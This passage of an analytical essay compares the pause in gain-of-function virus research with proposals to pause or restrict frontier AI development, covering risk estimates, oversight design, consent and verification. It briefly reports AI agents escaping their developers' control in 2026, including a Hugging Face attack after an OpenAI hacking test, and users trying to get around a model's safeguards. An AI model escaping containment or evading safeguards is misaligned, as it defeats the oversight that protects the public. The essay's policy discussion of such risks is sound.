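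Plenty of evidence supports the second step, at least as a report of what developers say. The British peer Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as writing that powerful AI could end up "in the worst case even destroying all life on earth". *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, a blog essay from September 2026, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5 to 10%. Alsumaria's *الخبراء في حيرة بسبب مرض مميت يصممه الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report, describes a newer study in which 272 researchers gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so the figure includes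 disasters that kill nobody.

By Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, ten laboratories working for a decade would have a 1 to 10% chance of causing a pandemic, which would kill 17 million people in the mildest case. The AI researchers in the 2024 survey gave a similar probability to an outcome hundreds of times as deadly, though the survey did not limit its question to a decade. But Fouchier could dispute each factor in Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation, whereas the survey answers are opinions, which give a critic much less to dispute.

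The developers' motives are also hard to judge. Virologists had a reason to play down the danger of their work. An AI executive who warns of extinction may be admitting a danger against his own interest, or may be advertising how powerful his product is. Advertising explains the survey results less well, since most of the thousands of researchers who responded presumably do not run AI companies.

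How far the precedent applies depends on the kind of halt proposed. Refusing a grant needs less justification than forbidding people to work with their own money. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban AI "superintelligence", with 20-year prison sentences for people working on it. The 2014 funding pause offers little support for a measure that severe. Pharmaceuticals and chemicals, among the industries that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists, are closer models for binding rules on private companies.

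### Lessons that other writers have drawn

Most published comparisons between pathogen research and AI concern the design of oversight and stop well short of proposing a ban. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) rewrote each of the NSABB's seven categories of worrying experiment for language models, the systems behind chatbots. For example, disrupting immunity became outpacing the tools that detect machine-written text, and changing a pathogen's host range became making misuse easier, so that more people could attempt it. They concluded that language model research was dual use research of concern, but said this did not mean it should be prohibited. They wanted developers to test models for deliberate and accidental harm and publish the results.

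The categories lose much of their usefulness in this translation to AI. In biology they cover a small class of experiments, but here they seem to cover nearly all research on language models, so an official still wouldn't know which projects to examine first. Grinbaum and Adomaitis saw a related problem in the biological rules, which had asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", a standard few biologists could apply in a laboratory.

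In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend "a scalpel rather than an ax". They would test biology models before release for abilities that could help cause a pandemic, rather than rely on lists of pathogens. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences using more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of New York's threshold. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Chan and colleagues propose an earlier review, before research begins, that considers whether safer alternatives exist, much as P3CO did for viruses.

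*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct use of the oversight record. It proposes sorting new pathogen data into five levels, according to how much the data could help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. Nearly all biological data would stay open, while approved researchers would analyse the most sensitive data inside secure computing systems. Some early evidence suggests this could help, since two large biology models did worse on tasks involving viruses when developers left viral data out of their training.

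Bloomfield and colleagues base their plan on four lessons from earlier research oversight:

- Rules should leave little room for local judgement. Their example of a bad rule is one that asks scientists what is "reasonably anticipated".
- The decision-maker should be neutral, neither hostile to scientists nor their funder.
- Researchers should get an answer by a fixed date and be able to appeal. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months, and appeals are difficult or impossible.
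- The rules should bind every scientist, whoever pays for the work.

The July 2026 pathogen policy applies part of the third lesson by normally limiting national reviews to 90 days, but it does not apply the fourth. The state AI laws bind private companies but provide no neutral body to decide whether a training run should start.

A forum user asked in *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?* whether some AI experiments are themselves gain-of-function research, meaning that they give a system abilities no sane person would want it to have. The user saw a dilemma because safety researchers may have to build part of a dangerous ability to test whether their tools can detect it. One reply suggested identifying the few functions that are dangerous, such as finding unknown software flaws. Another said that all technology is gain-of-function research on matter, and that the important question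 is how dangerous the new function is.

This narrower comparison fits the test that led to the Hugging Face attack rather well. Like the ferret researchers, OpenAI was studying a danger to prepare for it. OpenAI also had a better excuse, because a virus like Fouchier's might never have arisen in nature, whereas companies that keep training more capable models will probably make them better at hacking whether or not anyone tests for that ability.

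A rule could distinguish measuring a model's existing abilities, which resembles studying a natural virus, from training the model to improve them, which resembles enhancing a virus. Measurement would still need containment, as the July attack showed. The rule would also not cover dangerous abilities that emerge unintentionally from general training.

Joe Borelli, a former minority leader of the New York City Council, made a political argument from the gain-of-function precedent in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026). He argued that the government had failed by funding dangerous virus research without adequate safeguards. He rejected the "extreme approach" of the July ban as a model for AI, but wanted mandatory incident reports, federal attention to systems that companies use only internally, and some way to slow AI development. He also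 noted that 1,370 employees of AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to lead on global limits. Borelli blames gain-of-function research for COVID-19, which nobody has established, but his proposals don't depend on that claim, and the AI incidents of 2026 are reason enough for incident reporting.

### Differences between the cases

Governments could stop the virus experiments because they were paying for them. The Spectator Australia said of such research that "no venture capitalist would touch it". Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that the usual funding levers do not exist for the main AI developers. Governments would have to prohibit the work instead of withdrawing money, which is harder to carry out and harder to justify. But private funding also strengthens the case for some restraint. A public agency chose to fund the ferret studies, whereas a frontier training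 run needs no such approval. Its investors keep the profits while other people share the risk. AI companies can also afford oversight, such as OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, at a cost that might force a flu laboratory to close.

The 2014 pause covered a few studies in a large field, and virologists whose experiments were stopped could often do others. A frontier model is a general technology, and the same training run may improve its medical advice, its programming and its ability to attack computers. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* asks whether a moratorium would also have to cover related technologies that might make powerful AI possible with less training. This difference is a reason against a broad halt, but not against narrower ones such as the pauses in higher-risk training that Anthropic and OpenAI imposed on themselves.

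The evidence for AI risk is uneven across the three terms of Lipsitch and Inglesby's formula, though the AI case as a whole may look much more speculative than the laboratory one. Laboratory accidents have a long but patchy record, whereas nobody has seen an AI system cause a mass catastrophe. The first term would be how often a system gets out of its developer's control. OpenAI and Anthropic both recorded such failures in 2026, while flu transmission research had gone a decade without a recorded infection. The second would be the chance that an escape grows into a disaster nobody can contain, and the third would be the number of deaths. Virologists could estimate these from models of contagion and from past pandemics, but AI researchers have nothing comparable. The 2026 failures are therefore a good argument for stricter containment but a weaker one for predictions of extinction.

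The benefits of AI are much easier to see than those of the ferret experiments. People already use the products, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that broadly suppressing AI's scientific abilities could hold back medicine, public health and defensive research. This is a serious drawback, but a pause in training would leave existing models in use, so the loss would come from getting the next model later.

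Suppose the next model would save 100,000 lives a year, so that a one-year pause would lead to 100,000 deaths. On expected deaths alone, the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of killing all 8 billion people by more than one in 80,000. These figures are invented, and stakes this large can make almost any precaution seem worthwhile. The calculation is also useless unless the pause lowers the risk instead of just postponing it, which requires someone to improve the safeguards during that year.

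Competition matters more in AI than it did among the flu researchers. AI companies compete for customers and investors, and governments compete for military and economic advantage. Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the United States must keep its lead in AI and biotechnology. Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in.

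The argument that someone else will build it plays the same role in the AI dispute as the virologists' claim that nature might produce the same virus anyway. Unlike nature, rival companies and governments can agree to stop, so competition is a strong objection to one company or country stopping alone but a weaker one to rivals stopping together. Borelli concluded that the United States would need an agreement with China.

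Such an agreement would require each side to check that the other had stopped. This may be easier for AI than for virology, because an influenza laboratory doing forbidden experiments looks much like one doing permitted work. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes frontier training as dependent on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure" and a concentrated supply of chips, so international rules could focus on five to ten companies. Grinbaum and Adomaitis thought almost the opposite in 2023, because researchers were already reproducing capable models cheaply. Both can be right, since building the most advanced model takes enormous resources but copying or adapting a published one does not.

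Seeing a data centre isn't enough to know whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions, because the same machines can do both. Inspectors would need access to company records or to the machines. A ban on very large training runs would be easier to verify than a ban on teaching models to hack. Neither ban would remove copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

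### Consent to AI risk

If AI developers are right about the danger, they are, like the flu laboratories, imposing it on billions of people who have not agreed to it. Unlike the laboratories, they could answer that huge numbers of people choose to use their products.

Using a chatbot is weak evidence that someone consents to the risk of a global catastrophe. Customers agree to terms for a service, probably without having seen any estimate of extinction risk, and paying for today's model doesn't mean they approve of training the next one. More importantly, they can't refuse the risk. A patient who refuses the drug in a medical trial avoids its side effects, but someone who cancels a chatbot subscription remains in the same danger, apart from any effect of the company's tiny loss of revenue.

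Non-users have not made even that limited choice, and customers cannot make it for them. Airline passengers accept the risk of flying when they buy a ticket, but they don't consent for the people living under the flight path.

A better defence is that AI may benefit the people it puts at risk. Under Hansson's principle, it may be acceptable to expose people to a risk as part of a fair system that also benefits them. AI could meet this test more easily than the ferret experiments, because even people who don't use it may gain from new medicines or cheaper goods. But someone who loses a job to AI and cannot afford its products would bear the risk for little in return. A fair system would also limit the risk and give people some say over it.

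A pause would also affect people without asking them, including patients waiting for treatments that AI might help find. Their claim deserves weight but does not by itself rule out a pause.

Hunt reports that in late 2025 a coalition of researchers, politicians and faith leaders called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in". Requiring public buy-in is a form of collective consent, and more than anyone required before the ferret experiments. The proposal leaves open whose approval would count, and a vote in one country would again exclude most of the people at risk.

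AI companies have also begun making decisions about other people's risky research. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models that included five biological cases, three of them involving viruses. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson quotes an academic who worried that companies could judge such research dangerous and "just shut it down". Wain-Hobson is glad that a company raised the alarm, and points out that the users had tried to hide their identities and get around the safeguards. Refusing to help such users seems sensible. But no public body gave Anthropic the job of reviewing virology, and its refusals cover only its own models. A researcher can go to another provider or download a model that refuses nothing.

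### Whether restraint works

A halt can be justified even if it achieves very little. The history of gain-of-function research is stronger evidence that a limited halt can be reasonable than that it makes the world safer.

The precedent does show that researchers can comply with a pause. The flu researchers kept their moratorium, and 11 of the 21 paused studies never received an exemption. But nobody measured whether the risk of a pandemic fell. The absence of a laboratory-caused flu pandemic during the three-year pause is almost no evidence that it did, because on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, ten laboratories working through those years without a pause would together have had only a 0.3 to 3% chance of causing one.

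Writers on AI safety forums have argued about whether governments act after a disaster. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* takes a pessimistic view, partly because of how governments handled pandemic risk even after COVID-19, though it considers the objection that COVID-19 is only one example. In the comments, a reader asked whether new restrictions on gain-of-function research would change the estimate. The United States has since adopted such restrictions, which should count against the most pessimistic view. But they came more than six years after the pandemic began, and AI companies replace their leading models much faster than that.

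*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that the slow response to COVID-19 is a poor guide, because nobody could establish that an American laboratory caused the pandemic. It predicts something close to a shutdown of AI research if the public could clearly blame a large technology company for millions of deaths. The Hugging Face attack was a small test of this prediction. The blame was clear, and within three months the companies had paused some training and signed a voluntary accord, but Congress had not passed a binding law. Since the attack is not known to have hurt anyone, it can't show what would happen after a mass disaster. Even if governments did act decisively after millions of deaths, they would be too late to prevent them.

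Some campaigners have considered a gain-of-function ban as practice for AI bans. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* suggests that they would learn skills they could use against dangerous AI, although its writer recalls that leading biosecurity experts saw easier ways to make progress in their own field. The 2026 policy probably taught people something about defining a narrow category and building a review process around it. But learning to change the conditions on an NIH grant doesn't teach campaigners how to stop a private company or persuade China to stop one.

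The virologists' experience may be more useful to AI companies. The New Atlantis argues that scientists kept the debate about risky virus research among themselves for years, then lost it after COVID-19. Many resisted a broader review system in 2023 and faced a ban three years later. AI companies that want to avoid the same result have a reason to accept outside review while they can still influence its design.

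Anyone planning an AI pause also has to decide how it ends. Brookings warned that as a six-month moratorium neared its end, some people would want to extend it, others to lift it and others to replace it with different rules. The 2014 gain-of-function pause had no fixed end date, but its exit condition could be met without any laboratory becoming safer.

A pause in AI could end when a safeguard passes a test, as OpenAI's September pause roughly did. Outside evaluators could have agents attack a company's defences before and after repairs, and publish how often the agents escaped. The public could then see whether the pause had reduced that risk. Nobody collected similar evidence during the three-year pause in gain-of-function funding.
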